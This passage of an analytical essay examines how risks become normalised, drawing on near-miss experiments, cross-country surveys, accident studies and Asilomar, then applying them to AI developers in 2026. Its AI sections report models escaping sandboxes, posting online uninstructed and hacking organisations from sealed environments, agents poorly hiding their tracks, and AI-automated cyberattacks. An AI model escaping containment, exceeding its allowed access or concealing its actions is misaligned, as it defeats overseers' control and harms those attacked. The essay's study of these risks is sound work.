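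Another of their examples, music downloading, is weaker. In 2003 the American recording industry sued 261 people for sharing music files. By the following January downloading had fallen by 14 per cent, but the average number of files per user had risen from 59 to 63. They take this to mean that experienced downloaders ignored the threat. But the average would also have risen if the lightest users had stopped and nobody else had changed.

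### Two readings of a near miss

The people in the button experiments had only good outcomes. Organisations that handle dangerous technology also have near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, partly by chance. A near miss might make people more careful because it shows that the danger is real, but it might also make them less careful because nothing terrible happened.

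Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. The manager who escaped failure by luck received about the same ratings as the one who succeeded, and both managers' ratings differed clearly from those of the one who failed. Participants judged the result and gave little weight to how close the project had come to failing.

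The next experiments tested whether the same habit affects people's own decisions. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same failure data and gave only one group an extra paragraph describing near misses. That group was more inclined to take the riskier option. Its members felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. They should have lowered it if they were reasoning soundly that a system that had come through several scares may be tougher than it looked. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling of risk comes from association, while the probability estimate comes from applying rules.

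People can state the probability of a disaster correctly and still not be moved by it when they make a decision. This gap between knowing a risk and feeling it is close to what normalised risk requires.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can reduce or increase precaution, depending on how people interpret it. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held in decisions about household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise. The study covered only good outcomes that depended on chance, not last-minute rescues, where people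 might reasonably credit their own skill.

When a storm brings down a tree a metre from a house, the owner can correctly think either that the house came through a bad storm unharmed or that a slightly different gust would have put the tree through the bedroom ceiling. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss resilient and the second vulnerable, and attributes the difference to what people remember. A near miss that left no mark makes the hazard seem less threatening, while signs of harm counter that reassurance by connecting the hazard with injury and loss. On Dillon's account, people change their sense of how bad the consequences would be more than their estimate of how likely the event is. In terms of the rule for when a precaution is worth its cost, people who have had a resilient near miss act as though the loss L had shrunk, although a lucky escape provides very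 little evidence about the size of L.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, presented participants with a hurricane threat. People who had heard about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than either those who had heard about a near miss with obvious damage or those who had heard about no earlier event. They were no more willing to take risks in general than the other participants, but they felt more optimistic, and this optimism helped to explain their choices.

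Expertise does not seem to do much to stop near misses from reducing precaution. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes earlier studies by the same researchers in which both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane.

### Near misses outside the laboratory

Most of these hurricanes were hypothetical, and participants risked no damage by choosing to stay at home. Studies of real storms and injuries have produced less consistent results.

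In July 1996, some people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, whose study Dillon describes, found that the unnecessary evacuations played only a minor part in what people decided to do about Fran. They were looking for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop trusting forecasters, which differs slightly from coming to feel that one's house can survive a hurricane. Still, most people did not become complacent, which is evidence that a harmless scare does not reliably lower precaution.

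The evidence from farming is also mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of how Irish agricultural students perceive the risk of injury, summarises research in which some farmers became more careful after a close call, while others concluded that a serious injury was unlikely and that they could control the situation next time. The study cites three of the same papers for both findings, so some individual studies may have found both responses. There is some evidence that the extra care farmers take after a close call declines with time.

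A near miss seems to have no fixed effect on caution. Much depends on which description of it people accept, and in an organisation, whoever writes the report may decide this. Visible damage does not guarantee the more cautious interpretation, since NASA's engineers took even the eroded shuttle seals as evidence of a safety margin.

### Countries that live with a hazard

People live with power stations and pesticides for decades, far longer than the hour or so that experiments last. To study this longer exposure, *Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level* (Lima, Barnett and Vala, 2005) used a survey from 2000 in which representative samples in 25 countries had judged how much various technologies and activities threatened the environment. It compared the answers with how widespread each technology was in each country and how fast it was growing.

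People thought a technology was less dangerous the more widespread it was, which Lima and colleagues call the societal normalisation effect. People also thought it was more dangerous the faster it was growing, which is the societal sensitivity effect. Concern was highest where a technology was still uncommon but had recently grown a great deal.

The survey measured concern at a single point in time and did not follow any country as a technology became familiar, so it does not show that early alarm fades. The result is also difficult to apply to AI, because AI is already in wide use, which would predict less concern, and is still spreading quickly, which would predict more.

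Luís, Vauclair and Lima (2018), in *Raising awareness of climate change causes*, looked for the normalisation effect again with newer data and a single hazard. They used a survey conducted between 2009 and 2011 that asked 46,221 people in 33 countries how dangerous climate change is for the environment. Average danger ratings tended to be lower in countries that emitted more carbon dioxide per person (a correlation of −0.40). Norway, which emitted 11.7 tonnes per person, averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale, and Turkey, which emitted 4.1 tonnes, averaged 4.22. There were many exceptions. Japan emitted more than twice as much per person as Turkey, but its average rating was nearly as high, while Latvia emitted less than Turkey and had an average about as low as Norway's.

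Luís and colleagues argue that people in high-emitting countries know more about climate change and play down the danger to cope with that knowledge. In their statistical model, awareness of the causes of climate change accounted for the link between emissions and lower perceived danger. The effect remained after they controlled for gender, age, education, politics and where people lived, and a country's level of human development did not explain it.

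### Why the averages cannot show what individuals do

A pattern among countries need not hold among the people who live in them. In the climate survey, Luís and colleagues found that individuals with more education saw slightly more danger. Yet the average Norwegian respondent, with 13.3 years of schooling, saw less danger than the average Turkish respondent, with 7.2. Norway and Turkey also differ in wealth, industry, politics and much else, any of which could explain the difference in perceived danger.

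Country averages also leave out most of the variation in how dangerous people think climate change is. Only about 8 per cent of that variation was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. National emissions, with a correlation of −0.40, account for 16 per cent of the variation between countries, and so for a little over 1 per cent of the total.

The evidence for the coping explanation is weaker still. The survey measured awareness with one item, the false claim that a hole in the earth's atmosphere causes climate change, and counted people who rejected it as more aware. Someone could reject the claim without knowing much about the climate, or accept it and still understand that burning coal is a problem. Fifteen of the 33 countries have no score for the item, including the United States, Canada and Norway, three of the heaviest emitters. As Luís and colleagues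 acknowledge, most earlier studies found that people who know more about climate change see more danger in it.

They also ran their model in reverse, with perceived danger affecting awareness, and found a significant link in that direction too. They acknowledge that they inferred the process of normalisation from the data and had no information on how individuals dealt with the threat. They add that a calmer public might be justified in some countries because adequate policies are under way. The survey cannot distinguish this justified calm from normalisation.

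Among the quarter of respondents with the greatest environmental concern, the link between emissions and perceived danger disappeared, and Luís and colleagues suggest promoting such concern to prevent normalisation. But this result may reflect how they measured concern. Their scale included items such as whether people worry too much about human progress harming the environment. Anyone who scores high on that scale is likely to rate climate change as dangerous wherever they live, which leaves little room for ratings to differ between countries.

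Both of these studies measured opinions, but a person can think a hazard less dangerous and still support strict rules against it, or think it very dangerous and do nothing. The button and hurricane experiments were artificial, but they recorded what people chose to do.

### What accident studies add

None of this evidence concerns a team working under a deadline, the setting where the idea of normalisation began. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) provide the fullest collection of research on such teams in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers and kept 33, on industries including healthcare, oil and gas, rail, aviation and nuclear power.

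The review is a good guide to how people inside these industries see the process. Train drivers had begun interpreting signals in ways that kept trains moving faster, which made them more likely to pass a stop signal. Firefighters skipped safety checks before entering damaged buildings. Pilots told interviewers that they had grown used to flying in bad weather, and experienced pilots took more risks than novices, though they may also be better at flying in such conditions. Sedlar and colleagues used accounts like these to build a model in which people lose their sense of a risk, depart from procedure, suffer no consequences and so depart further. Pressure to produce, leadership, culture and the design of procedures all contribute to this cycle.

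The review found the same themes in all the main sectors, so the process is probably not unique to NASA. It also cites a study of the anomalies NASA reported on each shuttle mission. The number fell before the loss of Challenger and again before the loss of Columbia in 2003, and the researchers thought NASA had more likely got used to the anomalies than fixed them. The Columbia accident lends some support to this. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and months before foam destroyed Columbia, NASA had downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to an "action item".

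But the 33 papers in the review are weak evidence of cause and effect. Sedlar and colleagues classify 13 as conceptual articles, which present arguments but no new data, and seven as case studies. Most of the rest analyse incident reports, interviews or earlier literature. None of the 33 is a controlled experiment. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the papers for quality, because the usual tools do not suit conceptual work, and treated a paper's presence in an academic database as sufficient.

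The review found its papers by searching for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and close variants, and authors who use those phrases generally believe they have found an instance. The search would probably have missed a study of a refinery where familiarity made no difference. Many of the papers also start from an accident and work backwards, so, like the studies of Challenger, they cannot show how often a normalised risk ends in disaster. The review also cannot distinguish crews who cut corners because they had stopped seeing the danger from crews who did so because they were behind schedule.

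## How a risk can become normal before the harm has happened

People who grow careless about train crashes, refinery fires or hurricanes are ignoring hazards that have already killed people. The AI harms that most worry researchers, such as a system permanently escaping human control and killing everyone, have never happened. They are unexperienced harms, which people forecast or argue could happen but have no record of. It is less obvious how anyone could get used to such a harm, but people can get used to something close to it. What that is depends on what they have been able to see so far.

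### Four kinds of record

Some harms are visible and keep happening. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and most drivers know this and rarely think about it. Governments can at least count the deaths and so check whether a new speed limit works. Criminal use of AI is increasingly a harm of this kind. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, describes how an attacker used the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence, and AI automated about three-quarters of the attack.

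The space shuttle's O-rings gave repeated warning signs before the disaster. The closest parallel in AI is a model's escape from a sandbox, a sealed computing environment where developers can test a model safely. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a sandbox, reached the internet and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. The posts were not a catastrophe, but an escape would have to come before any catastrophe caused by a model that nobody can contain.

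Researchers have only forecasts of human extinction caused by AI. Many depend on recursive self-improvement, in which developers hand over the building of new AI systems to existing ones, and progress becomes too fast for people to oversee. Researchers can argue about each step of such a forecast, but they have no past cases to count.

Harm can also recur without anyone noticing. Workers breathed asbestos dust for decades before doctors traced their cancers to it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, a newsletter from summer 2026, reports a much milder example. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test that July, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, as early as April. A risk must be known before it can be normalised, so Anthropic cannot have normalised those break-ins before it discovered them.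 But a company may know that nobody reads its test logs and get used to that.

The same event can count as a harm or as a precursor, depending on which harm someone has in mind. The Mexican break-ins harmed the people whose records the attacker stole, but as evidence about extinction they are a weak precursor at best, because a human criminal was behind them.

### What becomes normal when the harm is missing

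A risky practice can become routine. A developer that has trained ten generations of models, each more capable than the last, may come to treat the eleventh as the next item on the schedule. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described his concerns about losing control of AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, from September 2026, he also said that OpenAI was pursuing recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier of research. Since he gave a reason, OpenAI appears to be accepting the risk deliberately. The risk would become normalised if people at OpenAI continued the work but stopped checking whether that reason still held.

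Precursors can become ordinary too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. The story made front pages. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, the urgency was gone within a month, and the biggest response in Washington was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Later events drew even less notice. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described what it believed to be the first ransomware attacker run entirely by AI, and few outlets outside the specialist press covered it. The passage on Claude Mythos Preview's escapes was deep in a 244-page document.

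The essay's own explanation is mostly about presentation. It suggests that the incidents of July 2026 drew attention partly because the companies themselves stressed their importance. If so, much of the earlier silence was due to ignorance. The Chinese operation is a better candidate for a normalised precursor, because many officials did hear of it. Even there, a weak response doesn't show that responses had weakened unless there was an earlier, stronger one to compare it with.

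Where there are neither harms nor precursors, people still have the warnings, and lately they have had numbers as well.

### An estimate of more than 10 per cent

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), wrote the same day that he personally saw a more than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. As Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he added that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and were not clearly on track to solve the problem. He later said that the risk from today's models was low.

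These two ratings are consistent. Hubinger's main worry is recursive self-improvement, so nearly all of the 10 per cent could come from models that do not exist yet. But a danger could still be missed, because every release decision is about a current model, while the alarming estimate is always about later ones. Suppose that reviewers rate each of the next ten models as low-risk. If Hubinger is right about the decade, there is a fair chance that one of those ratings will be badly wrong, and the reviewers will be able to give the same reasons for it at the time as they gave for the other nine.

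One way to tell a considered risk estimate from a normalised one is to work out what it implies for decisions. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, a precaution that removed a hundredth of it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In a population of eight billion, that would save an expected eight million lives, and very few precautions are too expensive to be justified by that benefit. A company might still have good reasons for rejecting one. It might think the estimate too high, doubt that the precaution would work, or expect a less careful rival to take its place. Anyone can examine such reasons and check a year later whether they still hold. If the company's managers quote the estimate in interviews but reject the precaution and cannot say which of these reasons they relied on, the estimate is no longer affecting their decisions.

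A considered estimate should also change as the evidence changes. Hubinger's depends on recursive self-improvement, so it should rise if AI takes over more of the research while alignment makes no progress, and fall if somebody finds a convincing plan. If it stayed at "more than 10 per cent" in both cases, it would look more like something people say out of habit.

By these standards, at least half of Hubinger's own estimate looks considered. He named the path to disaster and the missing plan, and he works on the problem for a living. It is much harder to tell whether the estimate affects what Anthropic does. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic froze and overhauled part of the infrastructure in which it trains its models, after finding that its checks were struggling to keep up with the number of new testing environments. This was a real precaution,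 but it responded to a particular fault and would have been just as sensible if everyone at the company had put the risk of extinction at one in a thousand. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a statement on the company's risk-taking, which now has more than 1,000 signatories, came out the day before. The sale does not show whether the estimate affects the company's decisions either, because a company that believed the 10 per cent figure could think that more money would help it reduce the danger.

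Coxon thought that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" and carry on either because they have not internalised the risk or because they are caught in a race. An agreement among rivals might change the calculation made by developers caught in a race. It is less clear what would help those who have not internalised a danger they can describe well.

Some people doubt the 10 per cent figure itself. An essay in Breakthrough Journal, written by long-time critics of apocalyptic claims about the environment, questions such probabilities and calls for the pathways and assumptions behind them to be shown. It points out that the high-profile incidents all involved models in training or testing, under conditions meant to probe their limits. Someone who has examined the pathways and found them implausible is right to disregard the figure, but a person who disregards it because they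 have heard it so often has not made any judgement about it, even if it turns out to be baseless.

### Learning caution from harm

Those who worry about unexperienced harms usually reason that people learn caution mainly from harm they have experienced. Since nobody has experienced the worst harms that AI might do, they conclude that people will not be cautious enough about them.

The premise about learning fits badly with the finding that people overweight rare events they read about and underweight those they learn about by trying. Barron and colleagues mention that part of this gap is statistical, because in a small sample most people meet a rare event less often than its true rate would suggest. If something goes wrong one time in twenty, someone who does it ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing go wrong. But small samples cannot explain the whole gap, because people warned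 late in the two-button experiments took more risks even when everyone had seen the same outcomes.

People who learn about rare disasters from experience are usually not cautious enough, because most of them never go through one, while people who read a description can be too cautious. The premise is therefore partly backwards for rare disasters. The few who do experience one may also learn the wrong lesson. In what psychologists call the "hot stove" effect, someone who has had one very bad outcome avoids the activity altogether and never finds out how it usually goes.

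If the gap carries over to AI, people closer to the technology should be more likely to underweight the risk of extinction. A newspaper reader knows about that risk only from descriptions. An engineer at a frontier developer has read the same descriptions but has also spent years around models that did not kill anybody, much like the participants who had made fifty choices without a loss before they read the warning. This is a large extrapolation, though, because the participants stood to lose $15 and knew the exact odds, whereas experts disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe.

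Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar, expects the opposite. He argues that familiar dangers often alarm the public more than they alarm experts, but that rare catastrophes worry experts more. AI fits this pattern in one respect, since a specialist at a frontier developer gave the 10 per cent figure. Both accounts can be right if Wiener's describes what experts say and the other describes what they do in their daily work. An engineer could give a higher probability of disaster than the public would and still release the next model on schedule.

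### Knowing without believing

The gambling experiments also rest on the assumption that people accept what they read. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks that people often don't when the subject is a catastrophe. In *Living with Uncertainty*, an article about nanotechnology, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2004) attack the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying protection. They think the obstacle is disbelief rather than uncertainty. They argue that people can know a catastrophe is coming and be unable to believe it, although logicians normally assume that anyone who knows something also believes it. Governments used to wait for a disaster to occur before they acted, as if it could not be foreseen until it had happened.

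Dupuy and Grinbaum explain this by saying that people decide by analogy with what they have met before. A singular event offers no analogies, so people facing one become paralysed and do nothing if they can. They also cite the English researcher David Fleming, who proposed that a community recognises a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. Hubinger is a counterexample because he announced a large risk and the lack of a solution together, though many of his readers may have responded as Fleming would predict.

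Dupuy's strongest example is climate change. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he notes that scientists had made global warming known more than a quarter of a century earlier but were ignored. He rejects the wide range of temperature forecasts as an explanation for the inaction, because half of that range came from uncertainty about what people would decide to do. But disbelief is only one possible explanation. Cutting emissions costs money now and mostly benefits other people later, so a voter could believe the forecast and still vote against a fuel tax.

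The remark about paralysis is more useful for AI than the remark about belief. A paralysed person follows the default, which for a householder with a hurricane on the way means staying at home, but for a company that has already scheduled a training run means training the model. Managers who cannot form any view about an unprecedented danger will therefore tend to carry on as planned without having decided to.

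Dupuy's account also raises a difficulty for the idea of a normalised forecast. Normalisation implies that people once responded to a danger and then responded less. If they never believed in the catastrophe, they had no earlier response to lose, and the problem is something other than normalisation. Coxon's remark that developers have not "internalized" the risk fits this case better than it fits a gradual loss of alarm. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* makes a related point by drawing on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine. A photograph can show a destroyed city but not the extinction of humanity, and "loss of control over superintelligence" is harder to picture than either.

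Dupuy and Grinbaum concede that people do sometimes see a catastrophe coming and adjust. To help them, they propose that people keep revising an image of the future that is repulsive and credible enough to make them prevent it. Their example is Sir John Stevens, the head of London's police, who said in March 2004 that a terrorist attack would inevitably get through and that his job was to make sure it did not. Bombers killed 52 people in London sixteen months later. His attitude may well have kept his officers alert in the meantime, but neither the remark nor the bombing can show whether it did.

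### Harms that offer no lessons

Few people dispute that the worst AI harms lie outside anyone's experience. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) examines what follows from that. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more until they have ruined it for everyone. Fishing fleets can empty a sea this way, but fishers see their catches shrink, and societies can learn from such experience to agree on limits. Wiener's uncommons are rare catastrophic risks. People misperceive and mismanage them for psychological and political reasons, and have no run of smaller losses to learn from.

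Wiener concludes that the best case for acting in advance is "the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty". This improves on the usual argument from uncertainty, because it is usually sensible to try something uncertain, such as opening a restaurant, and see what happens. But nobody can apply the lessons of a catastrophe that ends the trial. Different AI risks therefore call for different levels of caution. A company can release a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice, count the complaints and correct it. It cannot do the same with a model that might escape permanently, even if it thinks escape is far less likely than bad advice.

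Wiener also warns that precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. Similarly, opponents of an American slowdown in AI say that it would let China overtake the United States. *AISN #81* replies that Chinese developers often copy American models and would slow down too. Whoever is right, a trade-off between two dangers needs analysis, because an appeal to caution cannot settle it.

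### Asilomar

People can hold back their own work to prevent a harm that is still hypothetical, as molecular biologists did in the 1970s. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to join DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters to other DNA and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that an infected worker might spread the modified bacteria, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking all researchers to refrain from certain kinds of recombinant DNA work, which combines genes from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the estimated danger, and to defer the most dangerous experiments. The American government issued guidelines in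 1976 and loosened them over the next few years, as evidence grew that the danger was smaller than Berg and others had feared.

No recombinant organism had hurt anyone before the pause. The pause fully meets the definition of a precautionary response because it delayed experiments that people wanted to do. The short argument's conclusion is therefore false as a universal claim, though it may still hold as a tendency.

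Several things made Asilomar easier than a pause in AI would be. The researchers were few and knew each other, most depended on public grants, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. They could also name the experiments they were worried about. Laboratory workers had often caught diseases from ordinary microbes, so the scientists could picture a new microbe infecting them too. Asilomar is also famous because the researchers did take precautions. Fields in which nobody paused and nothing went wrong have no well-known conference, so one success cannot show how often people take precautions before harm has happened.

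OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 is a better example of precaution before harm than the control of nuclear weapons, because the company withheld a model over misuse that nobody had yet seen. The New York Times offered nuclear control as an encouraging precedent in September 2026, but it began after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown that same month, but their calls will count as precaution only if someone slows down.

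The argument also depends on how large the danger is, because "too weak" means weaker than the danger warrants. People who think the danger is small, like the writers in Breakthrough Journal, will say there has already been too much alarm. Human beings are bad at fearing what they have not experienced, which is a reason to distrust a feeling of safety but not evidence that the danger is large.

### Warnings that do not come true

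Dupuy retells a parable by Anders in which Noah is tired of warning of a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. He puts on mourning clothes, goes into the city and tells the crowd that he is grieving for them because they will die tomorrow. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help build the ark, "so that it may become false". Dupuy observes that people do not thank a prophet of doom if the disaster comes, and they laugh at him if it doesn't, even though his warning may have prevented it. Similarly, the epidemic feared at the time of Asilomar never happened, which may be because the precautions worked or because there was little to fear.

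The evidence on whether false alarms produce a "cry wolf" effect is mixed. In a 2009 study, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of the warnings had been false, and an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But for most South Carolinians who evacuated unnecessarily for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, the false alarm did not count against evacuating the next time. Tornado warnings may lose their effect faster because they are much more frequent than evacuation orders, but that is a guess.

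Some of this discounting is reasonable, since a siren that is wrong nine times out of ten is less reliable than one that is wrong half the time. It is still worth going down to the cellar when the siren sounds, because that takes ten minutes and a tornado could kill someone. The mistake is to conclude that an alarm can be ignored because it is often wrong, without considering how bad the harm would be if it were right.

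A tornado warning expires within the hour, but it is seldom clear when a warning about AI has failed. A 10 per cent chance of harm over a decade comes to about 1 per cent a year if it is spread evenly. A year without harm is therefore very likely even if the forecast is right, and anyone who calls it a false alarm has misread the forecast. A forecaster can exploit this, because nobody can easily check such a warning. Forecasts of precursors are easier to check. For example, a researcher who predicts that models will break out of sandboxes within two years can be publicly proved wrong.

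Warnings about AI had not lost their force through repetition by 2026. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, recalls that people had been warning about AI risk for years and that most of these warnings went unnoticed. Then Coxon's announcement drew more than 170 million views within days. Lambert argues that the year's incidents and breakthroughs had made people more receptive, and Coxon also attributed the response to the recent cyberattacks. *Warning shots*, an online essay by someone who has followed the subject for more than fifteen years, also finds that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026, and concludes that governments can be persuaded without a catastrophe.

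This is decent evidence that the public had not stopped responding to the warnings. It also partly restores the case that people learn from experience, because the public's attention seems to have come from a few real events, none of them a catastrophe. We can infer little from this about the people inside the companies, who had heard the warnings far more often. It is also not yet clear that the attention will lead to precaution, and President Trump responded by calling the claim that AI would take over the world a hoax.

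### Whether small incidents come first

If modest incidents can alert people to a risk, it matters a great deal whether they happen before severe ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think they will, and call this their continuity hypothesis. In a September 2026 essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that the year's events support it. Agents that escaped their developers' control were discovered, and became widely known, while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. The public reaction was fierce even though the damage was small. Kapoor and Narayanan leave open whether the companies will change their behaviour meaningfully, and they accept the answer as a test of their framework.

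The evidence so far supports the hypothesis that small incidents come first, since other uncontrolled agents followed the first one. But this evidence is biased because investigators find the agents that hide badly. If a few had hidden well, the public record would look the same. Anthropic discovered some break-ins months late, which shows that even clumsy agents can go unnoticed until someone looks. Small incidents can therefore give early warning only if people are searching for them.

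People can also see an incident and fail to learn from it. NASA kept launching the shuttle though it saw eroded O-rings on flight after flight. A truck bomb under the World Trade Center killed six people in 1993, but the response was much smaller than the one after the 2001 attacks. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, compares AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad from an unknown poison without realising that it is the mercury they all use. It suggests that people might learn from a near escape in a world with tight monitoring and an international coalition, but not in the world as it is. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on LessWrong, considers possible incidents such as AI-caused pandemics and attacks on critical infrastructure, and asks whether each is likely and would come early enough for anyone to react. It concludes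 that there may well be no incident that produces an adequate response.

That seems too pessimistic after the summer of 2026, when incidents much smaller than a pandemic led lawmakers of both American parties to demand answers. But those incidents were new to the public. The tenth sandbox escape will be a harder test of whether people still respond, because reporters will have covered nine others and the developer will have a standard form for it. Kapoor and Narayanan's hypothesis is about the order of events, so it could be correct even if people paid less attention to each one.

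The other objection is that the first severe failure may leave no chance to recover. Even if small incidents came first and people took every one seriously, the step from the worst survivable failure to an unsurvivable one could be too small to notice. Dupuy and Grinbaum describe systems with tipping points, which people can handle with impunity while they stay far from the threshold, so a cost-benefit analysis keeps giving the same reassuring answer until it suddenly becomes meaningless. An agent that its developer only just manages to shut down might differ very little in ability from one that it just fails to shut down. The events of 2026 do not settle whether AI has such a threshold. A developer that relies on small incidents for warning therefore has to decide beforehand which of them would make it stop, and to choose one well short of a threshold whose position it does not know.

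## How accepted risk can move developers' standards

Frontier developers' safety frameworks set out when to stop, but developers also revise those frameworks. If a company loosens a rule before one of its models would break it, outsiders have no violation to find. The company may have loosened the rule because it learned something about the hazard, or because people there got used to the danger. Barkett and colleagues make the fullest case that developers are getting used to danger, and suggest how to check.

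### Four mechanisms and three disasters

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure, trace them through three disasters and then look for them in AI companies.

Production pressure is the demand to deliver on time, which makes safety work look like an obstacle. Eventually, the people who want to wait have to prove that going ahead is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers had to before Challenger's last launch. Similar pressure shaped the Boeing 737 MAX. After Airbus announced its A320neo, Boeing modified its existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft, because this was faster and cheaper and spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. But the new engines were larger and changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the plane pitched up too steeply. Boeing first intended MCAS to act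 only in rare situations, but during development it gave the software more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Assessments found each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots could not override it, and 346 people died.

Barkett and colleagues argue that competition among a few frontier developers, and between the United States and China, has reversed the burden of proof in AI, just as schedule pressure did at NASA. The evidence for this is thin. Three of the four works they cite for it were published between 2014 and 2018, years before any developer had published a safety framework. Those works explain why a race would weaken caution, but they cannot show who bears the burden of proof when a company decides on a release today.

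Past success also gave false assurance before the Challenger disaster, when each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers treat a good benchmark score followed by an uneventful release as proof that both the model and the test are sound. Yet models that score well have often shown worrying behaviour that the benchmarks were not designed to detect. This shows that the tests miss some problems, but not that a good score has made any developer less careful with its next model.

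Structural secrecy arises when the ordinary division of work keeps safety information from the people who could act on it, without anyone deliberately hiding it. The historical case is the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve in one of the reactors stuck open on 28 March 1979. The operators saw confusing and partly contradictory readings and misunderstood what the reactor was doing, and part of the core melted. Over the years, staff had come to fix small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them, because they could not treat every fault as a crisis. These fixes worked, so daily practice drifted away from the written procedures, and what the staff knew about the faults never reached anyone with the authority to act on it.

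Three Mile Island only partly fits the idea of a normalised risk. Working around faults had become normal there, but the operators did not know that morning that the valve was open, so they cannot have got used to that danger.

In AI companies, safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately and have different incentives. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left frontier developers and complained that products came before safety. Such complaints are useful testimony, but when an employee resigns because executives overruled a warning, the executives had received it.

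The weakening of independent oversight is clearest in the 737 MAX case. Boeing's own employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers' concerns about the certification. Barkett and colleagues think this mechanism is perhaps the most advanced of the four in AI, since developers write, carry out and enforce the policies that are meant to restrain them. They are right that developers certify themselves, but outside oversight of AI developers has grown from almost none to a little, rather than weakened. It now includes a Californian law that allows fines when developers violate their own frameworks.

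Barkett and colleagues write that conditions in AI are consistent with normalisation, but that "consistency is not proof". One would also expect researchers to leave and policies to be revised in organisations that were learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues concede that people in AI safety are far more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage.

They do propose a partial test based on the history of the safety frameworks. If developers are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and should qualify or strengthen the thresholds. If developers are normalising risk, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses that let developers adjust for competitors should become more entrenched.

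### When the baseline moves

A company can also come to accept more risk without revising its standard, if that standard is a comparison. Marginal risk, for example, is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several possible baselines, including human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

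Measuring risk this way has good arguments behind it. Catastrophes are too rare to estimate their absolute probability well, but testers can often tell whether one model would help an attacker more than another. The comparison also shows whether a precaution would achieve anything. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, a filter on a new one will stop few of them, much as withholding GPT-2 achieved little once others had replicated it. A similar principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

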